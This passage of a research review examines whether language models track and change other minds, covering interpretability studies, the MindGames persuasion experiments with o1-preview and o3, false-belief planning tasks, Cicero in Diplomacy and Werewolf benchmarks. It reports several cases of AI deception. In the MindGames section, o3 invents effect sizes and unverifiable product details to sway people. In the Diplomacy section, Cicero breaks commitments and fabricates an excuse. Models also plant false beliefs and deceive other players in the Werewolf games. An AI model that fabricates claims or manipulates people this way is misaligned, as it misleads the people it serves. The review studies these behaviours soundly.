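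This router is what we would hope to find in a model that distinguishes what Anna thinks from what is true. It may not be specifically social, though. Steele and colleagues say the same arrangement also handles fiction and counterfactuals, which suggests a general way to track what is true according to whom. People may well do something similar, and a general mechanism can still support social understanding. They also caution that a pattern that passes their test may not be the model's own mechanism, and that their few story templates don't test whether a model can predict actions.

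### Looking for a part that does theory of mind

If a model had a small component for theory of mind, damaging it should impair social reasoning and little else. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) looked for such a component among the parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They estimated which parameters mattered most to theory of mind tasks, excluded those that also mattered most to ordinary text, and replaced the remaining ones with an average value.

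Changing as little as 0.001% of the parameters was enough to impair theory of mind. Llama-3-8B's average score on Kosinski's tasks fell from 61.7% to 49.0%, while random changes of the same kind had no such effect. But the models also got worse at repeating a passage word for word and at a general knowledge test. The changes disrupted how the models track word positions, which anything that relies on "first character" and "second drink" would presumably need. In Jamba, which handles positions differently, the researchers found no parameters whose loss clearly hurt theory of mind.

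The scores also need careful interpretation because the researchers tried a range of amounts of damage and reported the one that reduced performance most. In one version of Llama-3-8B, accuracy on false beliefs about a container's contents rose after the damage, from 87.5% to 96%, while accuracy when the character had looked inside fell from 41% to 17%. The damage apparently made that model more likely to treat people as mistaken.

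*Mechanist* (2026) reports a more specific candidate mechanism, "belief heads" in two families of small open models. These attention heads matter when a question is about what someone believes about a fact, rather than the fact itself. During training, the effect of disabling them grew or shrank along with the model's ability to answer such questions. This makes it more likely that the heads help the model answer them, but it doesn't show how much the heads matter for other kinds of questions.

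### From short stories to real people

All these methods work best on stories that differ by a word or two, because a swap is only informative if everything else stays the same. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a warning that swapping activations reveals a causal contribution in one particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm. Prakash and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence of lookbacks in less uniform stories, including ones like Noor's, but the model stored the information in different parts of its activations. When they added a third character and some characters could see others, no model could consistently work out who knew what.

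Harder stories reveal a related weakness in frontier models. The models De Haan and colleagues tested got perfect scores on the fourth and fifth levels of nested mental states, but You, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Belief Nesting* that the number of levels can be a misleading measure of difficulty. Suppose Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch somebody move a cake, and all know that the others are watching. The question "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has four levels, but the answer is simply where they all saw it go. The question gets harder if Ben leaves and Amy then sees the cake move again, because a model has to separate what Amy knows from what she knows Ben saw.

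A study by You and colleagues used questions in which each level of nested belief depends on a different event. Four frontier models, answering directly, averaged 73.5% at the first level and 20.0% at the fourth. People also did badly, though they couldn't reread the stories. Interventions on open models linked a common type of error to retrieving evidence for a shallower belief, such as what Amy thinks instead of what Amy thinks Ben thinks.

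The researchers then asked the models only to list who saw what, and had an ordinary program do the lookups. GPT-6 Sol's score at the fourth level of the written stories rose to 76%, from 42% when it reasoned step by step. So the model could extract most of the relevant facts from the story but had more trouble chaining the lookups together.

Conversations with real people rarely require tracking four levels of belief, but they have no narrator to state who can see whom. *CoSToM* (2026) proposes looking for a model's inferences about the speakers in a dialogue by inserting the model's activations into a second copy and asking that copy what a speaker believes or wants. A correct answer would be harder to interpret than one from a simple probe, because the second copy might do the reasoning itself.

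Some evidence suggests that models represent the people they talk to. Nguyen describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which probes could identify characteristics of the writer from a model's activations, with 80% average accuracy on real human conversations. But a user's characteristics differ from their beliefs about the topic under discussion, and a probe can't show that the model uses its representation of either. A better test would be to alter a model's representation of its user's beliefs in the middle of an argument and see whether the model's next response changes.

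## Can models find out what someone thinks and use it to change their mind?

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a conversation game with two conditions. In the revealed condition, the persuader sees a summary of what the target knows and values. In the hidden condition, the persuader has to ask about these things or infer them.

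The target chooses between three policy proposals, each of which raises, lowers or doesn't affect three things the target may care about. The persuader sees all nine effects, but the target sees only some of them. The researchers tell the persuader which proposal to promote and let it send eight messages of up to 300 characters each. It wins if the target ends up choosing that proposal.

### Why telling the target everything fails

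Suppose the proposals concern language models, and the target likes safety, speed of development and public trust equally. The target gives a proposal one point for each of these it raises, subtracts one for each it lowers, and ignores effects the target doesn't know about. The persuader wants the target to choose A.

| Proposal | Safety | Speed | Trust | Score at the start | Score after two well-chosen facts | Score with all the facts |
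|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no effect | raises (target doesn't know) | no effect | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | no effect | raises (target doesn't know) | raises (target doesn't know) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | lowers (target doesn't know) | no effect | raises | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The target stays with C if the persuader says nothing and picks B if the persuader reveals everything. To win, the persuader has to reveal that A raises speed and that C lowers safety, and say nothing about B. Revealing only one of these facts produces a tie that includes C, and in a tie the target keeps its earlier choice.

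In the hidden condition, the persuader can't tell from the table which two facts it needs. If the target disliked fast development, "A raises speed" would be a reason to reject A. So the persuader has to find out what the target likes and already knows, and work out how each further fact would change the target's choice. This is planning theory of mind as Ho and colleagues describe it.

In the original game, the target is a program that the researchers call naively rational. It believes whatever the persuader tells it about the table and always picks the proposal with the highest score, regardless of flattery or eloquence. It reveals its knowledge and values truthfully, but only when asked. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks whether each message states a fact from the table or asks about the target's mind, and the program sends a canned reply.

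A persuader could still win by luck. Two of the nine facts are necessary, two would spoil the plan, and five make no difference. If a persuader states *n* facts at random, possibly repeating itself, then

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the probability of avoiding both spoiling facts. The bracket is the probability that both necessary facts turn up among the other seven. Stating two random facts wins about 2.5% of games, and the best a random persuader can do is 7.5%, by stating six. The researchers rounded this up to 10% for their chance level when they tested models against the bot.

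### People and o1-preview

The 2025 study compared people with several models, mainly OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model. The 124 human participants played up to five games each, for about 200 games in each condition.

People won 29% of games when the target's mind was hidden and 22% when they could see it. With the target's mind revealed, o1-preview won 78%. With it hidden, it won 11 percentage points fewer than people did, and its score wasn't reliably above 10%. (Other figures in the paper imply hidden scores for o1-preview of anywhere from 10% to 20%.)

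DeepSeek-R1, another reasoning model, won about 70% of its revealed games, while GPT-4o and two Llama models won 20% or less. In the hidden condition, all four did about as badly as o1-preview. Reasoning apparently helped the models when they were told what someone thought, but not when they had to find out for themselves.

In its first message, o1-preview stated 2.3 facts on average, while people stated 0.5 and asked more questions. None of the human persuaders had won after one message, but 20% had after three and 29% after eight. The models did about as well after one message as after eight. In about an eighth of its hidden games, o1-preview revealed so much that the target worked out which proposal was best for it, and no true statement could then change its choice. This almost never happened when the model could see what the target knew.

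Some people never persuaded the bot, and others did so every time. Moore and colleagues suspect that many struggled with the instructions, since a persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

### o3 against the same bot

In 2026 the team published three more experiments with o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI released in April 2025. The first used the same bot and compared o3's results with the human results from the earlier study.

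| Persuader | Target's mind | Games won | Questions about the target's mind, per game | Facts stated, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | hidden | 6% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Humans | hidden | 29% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| o3 | revealed | 65% | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Humans | revealed | 22% | 3.4 | 2.4 |

A score of 6% isn't reliably below 10%, and is about what o3 would have got by stating facts at random. The gaps between o3 and people in either condition are much too large to be luck.

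The counts show that o3 did ask questions, but often too late. In one hidden game from the paper, it spent three messages arguing that a proposal would speed up development and raise public trust before it asked whether the target bot wanted these things. The bot disliked both. Later o3 made up sizes for the effects, including a "10-point swing" in safety, so that the sum would favour its proposal, but the bot ignored them.

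A human who won a different game first asked the target what it was choosing and what it liked, and learned that it disliked everything on the list. After one unhelpful argument, the player pointed out that the target's favourite would raise economic competitiveness while the player's own proposal would lower it, and the target switched.

The researchers think people build a causal model of the target and ask questions where that model has gaps, while o3 relies on learned associations. They also say that o3 "is not particularly sensitive to what it knows about the target". This seems too strong. o3 was poor at noticing when it lacked information about the target, but it used that information well when it had it. When it could see the target's mental state, it asked fewer questions, stated fewer facts and won more than ten times as often.

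### Replacing the bot with people

Most people are unlike a bot that responds only to facts from a table, so in the second experiment people replaced the bot as targets. The researchers assigned them values and partial information, and paid them a bonus for choosing the best proposal according to those values.

In the third experiment, targets used their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey that asked, for instance, whether they wanted the health of marine ecosystems to increase, decrease or stay the same. A persuader could now also win by changing what someone cared about. In both experiments, participants learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to a person or o3.

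| Target | o3, mind hidden | Humans, mind hidden | o3, mind revealed | Humans, mind revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

With human targets, o3 did better than human persuaders in every comparison. Its leads of 17 and 6 percentage points in the hidden condition could be due to chance, but its leads in the revealed condition were statistically significant.

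o3 won its hidden games against people while asking them almost nothing. It asked 0.4 questions per game in the role-play experiment and 0.6 when targets used their own values, but stated 4.4 and 5.1 facts. Human persuaders asked 1.6 and 1.3 questions and stated 1.9 and 2.6 facts. So o3 persuaded about half of its human targets by an approach that had almost always failed against the bot. This is the dissociation between modelling a mind and changing it.

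### Why people were easier to persuade

The researchers took the facts from each conversation with a human target and calculated what the rational bot would have chosen after hearing them.

| Experiment and condition | o3: persuaded the person | o3: would have persuaded the bot | Humans: persuaded the person | Humans: would have persuaded the bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned values, hidden | 51% | 2% | 34% | 2% |
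| Assigned values, revealed | 66% | 17% | 35% | 0% |
| Own values, both conditions | 66% | 12% | 45% | 4% |

Human persuaders' conversations with ordinary people would hardly ever have moved the bot either. People can plan carefully, at least some of the time, when they face a bot that only careful planning can persuade, but they rarely seem to do so with an ordinary person. The experiments therefore give no reason to think that human persuasion normally depends on planning theory of mind. Unlike o3, however, people could use it when the game required it.

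In the role-play experiment, the gap mostly doesn't come from human targets reasoning badly and falling for rhetoric. Their choices were never worse than the bot's would have been. They made the same choice in 61% of games, a different but equally good one in 20%, and one that was better for them in light of all the facts in the remaining 19%.

The bot's rule for ties helps explain this. Suppose the persuader in the example above mentions only that A raises speed. A and C now have one point each, and the bot stays with C. A person has no reason to stick with C in a tie, and may well go along with someone who keeps recommending A. A persuader can then win by praising its own proposal, without knowing anything about the target. The target also gains from the switch, because with all the facts A is worth one point and C is worth none.

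B would have been even better. Targets could earn a dollar for each best choice and persuaders a dollar for each success, but targets earned an average bonus of 9 cents and persuaders 55 cents. This suggests that targets seldom chose their best proposal, although persuasion often left them better off than before.

Human targets also volunteered information. For example, a target might ask which option was best for the environment, revealing a value before the persuader had asked about it. The researchers think this may have helped o3 more than it helped human persuaders, because o3 is good at working out which facts will change someone's mind once it knows what they think, but bad at finding that out. However, if persuaders had won mainly by using what targets volunteered well, their arguments should also have worked on the bot, and they rarely did.

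Persuaders must therefore also have won by means that didn't work on the bot. In a role-play game about school lunches, a target favoured a plan that would give students more choice. o3 replied that too many choices lead children to eat less healthily and throw away more food. The target wavered and eventually agreed to o3's plan. o3's reply used something the target had said, but answering an objection someone has just made takes very little understanding of them.

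In a game about ocean energy, where the target judged proposals by their own values, o3 wrote that its plan's slow turbines would prevent fish strikes, that their frames would act as reefs, and that 2% of revenue would fund kelp and coral restoration. The scenario specified only whether each proposal would raise, lower or not affect energy production, marine life and the coastal economy. The target could not check the details o3 added, and chose its plan.

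The researchers suggest that o3 won by flooding people with information, perhaps because its training had rewarded long answers, or by recycling familiar arguments on each topic. Their statistics don't support a simple version of the flooding explanation. After they controlled for the persuader, whether the target's mind was hidden, and message length, the number of facts stated didn't predict success in either experiment with people. Longer messages went with less success in the role-play games.

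However, the count includes only the nine facts in the table and leaves out the fish, the reefs and the kelp. This makes it a poor measure of claim density, which is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation.

The researchers relate this to the elaboration likelihood model, a psychological theory that people sometimes weigh the content of an argument and sometimes rely on easier cues, such as how confident it sounds. They predict that people would be better than o3 at persuading targets who weigh the content carefully, because tailored arguments should matter more to those targets. The bot experiment fits this prediction, but the researchers haven't yet tested the prediction by varying how carefully human targets think.

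### Failing to understand or failing to ask

We can conclude that o3 persuades people without planning theory of mind only if we know that its failure against the bot was a failure of planning theory of mind. When o3 was told what the target knew and valued, it was much better than people at calculating which facts would change the target's choice. It mainly had trouble finding out what the target knew and valued.

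According to the researchers, a persuader can win a revealed game by association, matching what the target likes with what a proposal offers. But in the example above, matching would also lead it to mention that B raises speed and trust, which the target likes just as much. To see why it should keep quiet about B, the persuader has to consider what the target would choose if it knew more. That looks a lot like planning with a model of beliefs and desires. However, the revealed condition can't show whether o3 is planning this way or just adding up scores, as it would in a puzzle about shopping baskets, without treating them as anybody's beliefs.

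Moore and colleagues argue that knowing what to ask is essential to theory of mind. Alternatively, the models may be weak at gathering information over several turns, even in tasks that don't require understanding what someone thinks. Developers train chatbots to be informative, which may also lead them to offer information rather than ask questions.

The 2025 study has some evidence on this. The researchers changed the hidden game in four ways and had o1-preview play each version twenty times:

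- *A hint.* They told the model that it might ask about the other player's knowledge and preferences. It asked more, but this didn't improve its results.
- *An example.* They showed it a game in which the persuader asked about everything and then stated only the necessary facts. It won 60% of its games, up from 20% in the ordinary version.
- *A menu.* They replaced free conversation with a fixed set of moves: asking what the target likes, what it knows or which proposal it prefers, and stating facts. The model could combine these as it wished. It won 80%, about as many as when it could see the target's mind.
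- *No minds.* They replaced the other player with an automated system that approves experiments on rare metals, and avoided words such as "think" and "believe". They report no improvement in success from this change.

The menu result shows that o1-preview could collect the information and use it, though it didn't tend to do so unprompted in ordinary conversation. This limitation matters because real conversations don't come with a menu, but it is much narrower than having no causal model of other minds. The menu may also have helped by letting the model state only the facts it intended, without sales talk that might reveal others.

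The result doesn't extend to all models. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the menu. The models without reasoning asked more questions in every version, in some cases in every game, but didn't win more often, so finding out what the target thought wasn't their only obstacle.

In the version with rare metals, the model did no better with a screening system than with a player, which suggests that the problem isn't specifically social. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes a purer test of information-seeking, in which a model has to identify what information is missing from a task, ask for it over several turns and stop when it has enough. A model that did well on that test but still failed in MindGames would have trouble understanding minds in particular.

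People also had an advantage unrelated to theory of mind. They played up to five games in a row, so they could learn how the bot worked, and some started winning after their first game. The models began every game with no memory of earlier ones. The example game gave o1-preview something like people's experience of earlier games, and it then won about twice as often as they did. That makes it hard to attribute the original gap purely to social ability, although the comparison was unfair to people, who weren't shown the example of perfect play. Comparing the models with people's first games alone would be fairer.

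The 2026 paper says that o3 "shows no evidence of" planning theory of mind, but that, apart from weak memory or planning, the results could reflect difficulty in tracking who knows what or a poor fit with such an uncooperative partner. The evidence therefore supports the claim that o3 persuaded people without first finding out what they thought, and failed when the game required it to find out. That is weaker than the claim that o3 has only an associative theory of mind.

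### How reliable the numbers are

The bot depends on GPT-4o to recognise facts and questions. A human rater checked GPT-4o's judgements on 74 of the 9,088 messages from all three experiments. The two agreed on whether the persuader had stated a fact in 89% of messages, and on whether it had asked a question in 95%. GPT-4o missed eight of the 34 messages in which the rater found a fact, but never reported a fact where the rater found none.

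These errors probably don't explain why o3 failed against the bot when the target's mind was hidden, since o3 won 65% of the time with the same classifier when the mind was revealed. They matter more when calculating what the bot would have chosen after a conversation between two people. The bot needs two particular facts, so if the classifier misses one, the conversation will often look less convincing than it was.

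A bigger problem in the experiments with people is that the researchers excluded every game in which the target's choice before the conversation didn't fit the target's values. This removed 182 of 366 completed games in the role-play experiment and 224 of 370 in the experiment with people's own values. The 94% for o3 comes from 18 games and the 43% from 23. With 10 wins in 23 games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 65%, so finding no significant difference between o3 and people doesn't mean that they were equally good.

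In the last experiment, the rule also removed 75% of o3's games but only 49% of the human persuaders' games. The two rates would be expected to be similar, because the rule depends only on what targets chose before the first message, and the researchers assigned targets to persuaders at random. Each target played several games, so a few unusual people may have caused much of the imbalance. Whatever the reason, the targets who remained may have differed between the two groups.

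The researchers repeated their analysis with all the completed games. This is a useful check, although some of the extra targets may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start.

| Finding in the experiment with people's own values | With exclusions | With all completed games |
|---|---|---|
| o3 beats humans when the target's mind is hidden | no (p = 0.58) | yes (p = 0.007) |
| o3 beats humans when the target's mind is revealed | yes (p = 0.013) | yes (p < 0.001) |
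| o3 does better with the target's mind revealed than hidden | yes (p = 0.005) | no (p = 0.13) |
| Revealing the target's mind helps o3 more than it helps humans | yes (p = 0.043) | no (p = 0.26) |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. Testing seven hypotheses makes false alarms more likely. After a standard correction for this, the last result in the table isn't significant even with the exclusions (p = 0.13). o3's lead in the revealed condition narrowly misses significance after correction with the exclusions (p = 0.051), but is clearly significant with all the games.

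In both experiments with people, and in both analyses, o3 did far better than chance when it couldn't see the target's mind. This is the most robust finding, and the one that matters most for the dissociation. The findings on how much better o3 did when it could see the target's mind are less robust. A jump from 43% to 94% would mean that o3's influence on real people depended heavily on knowing what they valued, even if it could sometimes persuade them without knowing. But the result from all the games gives little support for a jump of that size, and the role-play experiment found no significant gain.

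### Later models

The controlled evidence comes from models released between 2024 and April 2025, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of MindGames with a newer model. o3's failure when it wasn't told what its target thought may be out of date, especially since a better prompt helped its predecessor. There are some signs of progress on related tasks. GPT-5 did better than people in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, completing about 80% of the tasks, which required it to give others particular beliefs through its actions.

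*Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested newer models against simulated targets in two games, MakeMePay and MakeMeSay. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-V3.1 all did well overall. Claude had little success with targets that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability, but often succeeded with targets that weighed evidence less rationally. A strictly rational target was also the hardest for o3 to persuade. But the study didn't compare persuaders who knew the target's beliefs and values with persuaders who had to discover them, so it doesn't show whether the newer models have learned to ask about them.

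## Can models steer other agents through actions and in games?

A persuader in MindGames can influence its target only by talking, but people also change one another's beliefs by controlling what others see, as when a parent hides presents while the children are at school. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater and colleagues test whether models can plan this kind of influence. Their test, NCP-ExploreToM, gives a model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with, which it must bring about without conversation.

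### How to give Olivia a false belief

The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects between rooms or containers, and change an object's properties, such as a laptop's charge level. Characters always go where the model sends them and do nothing on their own. They notice everything that happens in the room they are in, and believe only what they have seen.

Some goals require a true belief. For example, the goal may be for Liam to believe, correctly, that Ava is in the break room. The model only has to send them both there.

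A false belief takes more care. In an example from the instructions for human participants, Olivia should believe that the laptop is in the break room, but she should be in the cafeteria and the laptop in the reception. The solution has three steps:

1. Move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, where she sees it.
2. Send Olivia to the cafeteria.
3. Move the laptop to the reception.

If the model swapped the last two steps, Olivia would see the laptop leave.

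Other goals concern beliefs about beliefs. Suppose the laptop must end up in the break room, with Olivia thinking it is in reception and Liam thinking that Olivia thinks it is in the break room. One solution is to show both of them the laptop in the break room, send Liam away, show Olivia the laptop in reception, send her away too, and then return the laptop to the break room.

### GPT-5 against a human group

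Slater and colleagues created 120 goals, some of which combined two or three simpler ones. They placed each goal in five settings, making 600 tasks: a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception. Six models attempted every task. Forty people did 15 tasks each, after passing two practice tasks. They did the tasks by dragging characters around a picture, because people in a pilot had done badly on a text version.

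The researchers also made a spectator version of each task. The model read a story in which the goal had been achieved, and passed if it correctly answered every question about who believed what and where things were.

| | True beliefs, by acting (160 tasks) | False beliefs, by acting (440 tasks) | False beliefs, by answering questions (440 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88% | 80% | 77% |
| Humans | 89% | 55% | not tested |
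| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 48% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 77% | 36% | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 34% | 84% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 0.2% | 10% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86% | 0% | 7% |

(The figures in the first column follow from the variances that the paper reports.)

GPT-5 was the only model to beat the human group. Its whole lead came from cases involving false beliefs, and it did about as well as the humans in cases involving true beliefs.

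The two Haiku models, which are small and older, produced true beliefs in the characters as reliably as people did but almost never produced false ones. They may simply have gathered the characters and objects in the right places, which shows everyone the facts, without considering what the characters believed. Slater and colleagues argue that even true beliefs require theory of mind here, because the characters have to witness the relevant events. The Haiku results suggest that a model can often meet this requirement incidentally, so the false-belief tasks are the better test of theory of mind.

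Both people and models were better at instilling true beliefs than false ones. The researchers call this a positive signal for alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) because it suggests that models are better at informing than at deceiving. But the gap shrinks from over 85 percentage points for the Haiku models to about 8 for GPT-5, so this reassurance may not last.

How well a model answered questions about characters' beliefs was a poor guide to how well it could change those beliefs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the questions but achieved only 34% of the same goals by acting. GPT-5 did slightly worse on the questions but achieved more than twice as many goals by acting, and it completed 74 tasks whose questions it had failed. The researchers aren't sure why, but suggest that training models to act as agents may make them better at tasks that require acting.

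The paper describes GPT-5 as less robust than people because its success varied more from setting to setting. Its pass rate on false-belief tasks had a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points across the five settings, compared with about 2 for people. Chance could produce a spread of that size with only 88 such tasks per setting, so this is weak evidence of a difference. The number of goals had a larger effect, with GPT-5 passing only 60 to 70% of false-belief tasks that combined three, four or five goals.

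### Beliefs that a model can compute

GPT-5 succeeded in NCP-ExploreToM, while o3 failed in the hidden condition of MindGames. GPT-5 is a newer model, which may explain part of the difference, but the tasks also differ. In NCP-ExploreToM, everybody starts in the same room with no prior opinions, and the rules fix how beliefs form. A model can therefore compute what Olivia believes from a record of what happened while she was in the room, without asking her anything.

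This makes the test more like the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 did much better. Slater and colleagues suggest that models that do well on their tasks might still fail in real situations because of other demands, such as metacognition, which includes noticing what one doesn't know. o3 failed in a similar way when it argued for a proposal before asking what the target wanted.

The test also leaves out desires. Olivia doesn't care whether she is in the cafeteria or somewhere else, and she never refuses to go. So NCP-ExploreToM covers only half of what the post office example from Wu and colleagues requires.

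Still, GPT-5 had to choose actions for their effects on beliefs, which takes more than predicting where Sally will look. It may have worked backwards from the goal using a simple rule, that people think things are where they last saw them. The researchers don't rule out such shortcuts. That rule would be a small causal model of belief, adequate for characters who only watch and remember.

### Cicero and the value of talk

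Unlike Olivia, players in a board game have their own aims and may not cooperate. In Diplomacy, seven players control European powers on the eve of the First World War. They negotiate, then submit moves that may not match their promises. Meta's program Cicero, which combined a language model with a strategic model, played in an online Diplomacy league in 2022. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game.

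Cicero's strategic model chose a set of moves, and its language model then wrote messages to fit them. Its wins could have come from either part, although news reports credited Cicero with skill in negotiation.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to separate the two. They had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, only three of the seven copies could send messages. In a third of the games, those three wrote freely. In another third, only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest, random messages from old games replaced theirs.

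The most useful kind of message gained Cicero only 0.2 more supply centres (the territories players need to win) than random messages did, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8 more. Conversation evidently did little for Cicero in these games, though the other copies of Cicero it played against may be unusually hard to influence this way.

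The researchers then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. A copy of Cicero won 20 of them. Before each round of negotiation, the human players entered the moves they were planning, so the researchers could count a suggestion as persuasive only if the recipient followed it and hadn't already planned to. By this measure, 21.1% of people's suggestions to other people succeeded, compared with 10.9% of Cicero's suggestions to people.

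Part of this gap may come from distrust. Players knew that they were facing a bot, and by the end of a game they could usually tell which players it controlled. They thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet, by the researchers' rather error-prone count, Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people broke theirs to one another. People also lied to Cicero more, marking 5% of their own messages to it as lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276).

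*AI Deception* (2023) describes a more deceptive Cicero. In one game, it made a commitment it never intended to keep. In another, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage, it made up an excuse about a girlfriend. These examples show that Cicero sent deceptive messages, but not that it won because of them. Wongkamjan and colleagues' results suggest that it won mainly by choosing good moves.

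### Werewolf among models

Werewolf depends more on talk than Diplomacy does, because players have no armies to move. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used an eight-player version. Two players are werewolves and know each other's role, while the other six are villagers and know only their own. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, a villager called the seer learns another player's role, and a villager called the doctor protects someone. Each day the survivors talk and vote on whom to expel. The villagers win if they expel both werewolves, and the werewolves win if there are as many of them left as villagers.

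Eight models played 31,472 games, with no human players. The researchers rated the models by Elo, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first with 151 points, followed by Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 124, GPT-5.2 with 122 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 110. GPT-5 mini came last, and its rating was set to 0.

These differences are small. A lead of 151 points means doing better about 70% of the time. At chess the same two models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini, were 800 points apart, which means winning about 99% of the time. A Werewolf player also depends on its role and its teammates, so it takes many games to rank models reliably. The full set of games had no cycles, in which model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, but when the researchers drew samples of only 1,000 games, they found an average of two per sample.

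Doing well at Werewolf didn't guarantee success at other games that require judging an opponent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview lost money at poker, where GPT-5.2 did best. Performance within Werewolf also varied by role. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning hurt their team when they played the seer, and the researchers suspect the models had trouble sharing what they knew without arousing suspicion.

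Some of the play does look like planning. Under the usual rules, villagers could win by having the seer announce its role at once and the doctor protect it every night. The werewolves then couldn't kill the seer, who checked another player each night. When copies of Gemini 3 Pro Preview filled all eight seats under these rules, the villagers won 73% of 500 games. Their win rate fell to 57% when the researchers changed the rules, for instance by forbidding the doctor to protect the same player two nights in a row. The seer and doctor coordinate well in this strategy, but it works because the villagers hardly need to read anyone's behaviour.

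A player's vote is a limited guide to what that player has worked out. Models tended to settle on a target during the discussion and then vote together, because a dissenting vote might give away a role or private information. A werewolf has reason to vote with the group, and so does a seer who knows that the group is wrong.

Going along with others may also help a model win. In *Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a questionnaire to measure whether models tend to assert themselves or accommodate others, then had each model play 72 games of Werewolf in random roles. The more accommodating models won 54 to 57% of their games, compared with 40 to 51% for the more assertive ones.

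He and colleagues also assigned roles deliberately, in sets of 20 games. Werewolves won 45% of games in the two set-ups where accommodating models played them, but only 10% in two where assertive models did. They infer that keeping a low profile helps a werewolf hide. That is plausible, but the sets are small for a game as noisy as Werewolf, and the models differed in more than assertiveness.

### What winning against other models shows

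A high win rate may reflect the weakness of the opponents. *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a Werewolf test by the start-up Foaster in which seven models each played ten matches against every other. The Decoder reports that GPT-5 won 96.7% of its matches (58 of 60). As a werewolf, it had a "manipulation rate" of 93% on both the first and the second day, which no other model could sustain. GPT-5 clearly outplayed six other models from 2025 or earlier, but these figures don't measure how many people it would have fooled.

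Models may be easy to fool. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues) describes them as convincing deceivers but weak at detecting deception. *CaM-Wolf* (2026) reports that werewolves won far more often than villagers with every model and prompting method tested, and attributes most of this gap to the models' difficulty in weighing incomplete information. If so, a werewolf's success depends as much on the villagers' poor judgment as on its own skill at lying. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) makes the related point that rating models against one another doesn't show how they compare with humans.

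Winning may also require less understanding of other players than it seems to. In *Triadic Werewolf*, Mittal (2026) argues that in a game with two sides, every suspicious remark suggests that the speaker is a werewolf, so a model that recognizes how guilty people talk can do well without considering what anyone wants. Mittal's version adds a jester, who wins if the others vote to expel him. A player who sounds guilty may now be a werewolf who has slipped up or a jester trying to sound guilty, and telling them apart requires thinking about their aims.

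Fu's *Who's the Impostor?* examines what correlates with influence in a simpler game. Three of four players share a secret word, and the fourth, the impostor, has a related one. The players describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Over 90,720 games among nine models, a model's influence correlated strongly with its position in the network of votes (about 0.87). Models that were better at spotting the impostor also tended to have better results, but that correlation was weaker (about 0.61) and could have been due to chance. However, position in the network partly reflects who votes with whom, so it describes influence more than it explains it.

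Games between models are still useful because they show whether a model can keep a secret, coordinate and adapt over many turns, and they are practical to repeat thousands of times. They can also get harder as the opponents improve, unlike a fixed set of false-belief stories.

### Role-play with a model as judge

Most social interactions have no winner, so SOTOPIA, a role-play environment from 2023, gives two models characters and private goals. For example, one character might want to sell a sofa for a good price, while the other wants to buy it cheaply and stay on good terms. A language model then grades the conversation on criteria such as whether each character achieved its goal and how the conversation affected their relationship.

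Role-play graded by a judge covers tact, compromise and relationships, which Werewolf mostly leaves out, but a judge's grade is weaker evidence than a win. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues prefer games with definite outcomes because human and model judges apply inconsistent standards and may favour long or flattering answers. A model that writes the way the judge likes could score well without having much effect on its partner. And if the partner is a model trained to be agreeable, a model playing a seller may get a good price from a buyer that would have agreed to almost anything. These grades are more useful for finding obvious social blunders than for estimating how well a model would do with people.

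### Games against people

Several recent studies have put people and models in the same game, though most are small. A study by He and colleagues placed one person among seven models in Werewolf. The person's side won 7 of 10 games when the person was a villager and 8 of 10 when the person was a werewolf. The second result is weak evidence that people can deceive models at least as well as models deceive one another, because it comes from only ten games and the person's fellow werewolf was a model.

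In *MultiMind* (2025), eight volunteers each played ten games of a one-night version of Werewolf with four AI players. MultiMind adds a component that predicts how suspicious the other players will be, and uses those predictions to choose what to say. It won more often than the other AI players and received the fewest votes from people. The researchers had trained the component on data from human games, which they think made it better at deceiving people but slightly worse at deceiving other programs. If they are right, skill at deceiving one group is not a reliable guide to skill at deceiving the other. The result shows that predicting other players' suspicions can help, but because MultiMind used an added component to do this, it doesn't show that a language model can do so unaided.

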